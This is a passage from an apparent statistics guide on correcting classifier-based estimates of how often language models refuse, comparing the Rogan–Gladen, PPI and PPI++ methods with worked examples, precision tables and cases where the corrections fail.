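Here r is the reported rate among n replies, π is the corrected rate, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ refusals and m₀ non-refusals. For 1,000 replies, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 35%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labelling more non-refusals would reduce it most. Lee and colleagues also recommend an adjustment for small samples.

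Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, takes another approach. People label a random sample of the replies in the study, and the difference between their labels and the classifier's corrects the total:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (classifier's rate in the rest − classifier's rate in sample)

Suppose a study has 10,000 replies and people label 200 of them. People label 19% of those 200 as refusals, while the classifier labels 25% of the same 200 and 26.4% of the rest as refusals. Both versions of the method add λ times the 1.4-point difference between the classifier's two rates to the human rate. The original sets λ to 1, which gives 19 + 1.4 = 20.4%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which here would be about 0.58 and gives 19.8%.

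Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the precision of each method. For this study, with a true rate of 20% and the safety model's error rates, their formulas give:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.5 points |
| PPI | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. The PPI++ estimate is about as precise as one from 344 human labels would be, so the classifier saves some of the labelling work, but not most of it.

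A poor classifier may not even reduce the number of human labels needed. Chen and colleagues had language models predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and used human labels for 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 per test. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the usual formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide.

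A classifier that returns probabilities may be more useful if researchers keep them. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using all the label probabilities instead of only the top label can affect the precision of corrected estimates. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many human labels a planned study needs.

### When the correction fails

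The Rogan–Gladen correction is wrong when the classifier's error rates differ in the new data. Suppose a new model words its refusals differently and the safety model now detects only 60% of them. If the true refusal rate is 20%, the measured rate is 21.6%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 13.3%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

Such changes are likely. Yang and colleagues tested a phrase list that agreed with human labels in 68% of cases, while the list Joad and colleagues tested agreed in 90.0%. The two studies used different lists and different replies, and the 90.0% figure excludes replies on which the annotators disagreed.

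A change in the true rate causes a different problem. If refusals rise to 50% and the safety model's error rates stay the same, its measured rate is 48%, which Rogan–Gladen corrects to 50%. PPI with old labels would subtract the earlier 6.4-point difference and give 41.6%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. A fresh random sample of human labels avoids both problems, and PPI++ then makes better use of the sample than Rogan–Gladen does.

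Comparisons between models are especially fragile. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, estimated that Gemma was 21.8 or 33.0 points less accurate, depending on the judge, and the intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.09 or 0.18 for those answers, so the division magnified every error. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma higher but overestimated the gap at 13 to 15 points.

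The same thing can happen when a study compares prompts. In Crayton's balanced sample, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. On 300 matched cases, the software measured a 9.3-point rise in unsupported claims when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, compared with a neutral prompt. The reference labels showed a rise of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so the true difference is uncertain.

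Detecting rare entries requires extremely high specificity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items belong to a category, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate.

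Checking only the replies that a classifier flags shows how often its flags are correct, but not how many cases it misses. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), for example, 63 of 67 replies flagged by a phrase filter were refusals, and the four errors came from phrases in the middle of long answers.

Replacing human labels with another language model's labels is also risky. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulates a medical classifier and finds that imperfect reference labels can distort its measured sensitivity by as much as 0.37 when 10% of patients have the disease. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels, but requires their errors to be independent after accounting for known shared causes. Models that misread the same indirect refusals for an unknown reason would violate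 that assumption.

### Choosing a method

The methods are easy to compare because each can run on the same labelled sample. For the six-entry list, label scoring is a good starting point with an open model, because a threshold can be set on its scores. With a hosted model that accepts a fixed list in its schema, masking is simpler, preferably after the model has done some unconstrained reasoning. Nearest-neighbour mapping on its own makes most sense when a wrong but related entry does little harm.

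| | Masking | Label scoring | Nearest-neighbour mapping | Retrieve, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to probabilities | Control over them, or a provider that enforces the list | Needed for every entry | Not needed | Not needed for the shortlist; depends on how the model chooses |
| Length of list | Best when the entries fit in the prompt | Best when the entries fit in the prompt | Thousands or more | Too long for one prompt |
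| Confidence | None unless the software saves the probabilities | A score for every entry, which needs calibrating | Similarity, often a poor guide to meaning | Good if the software scores the shortlist |
| Cost per case | One short answer, plus any reasoning | One pass over the prompt, plus a little for each entry | One embedding and a search, plus the free output | A search and a language model call |
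| Error to expect | A valid entry that doesn't fit, especially when none does | Overconfidence, or similar entries that split the probability | An opposite, or the right subject with the wrong degree or purpose | A right entry missing from the shortlist |
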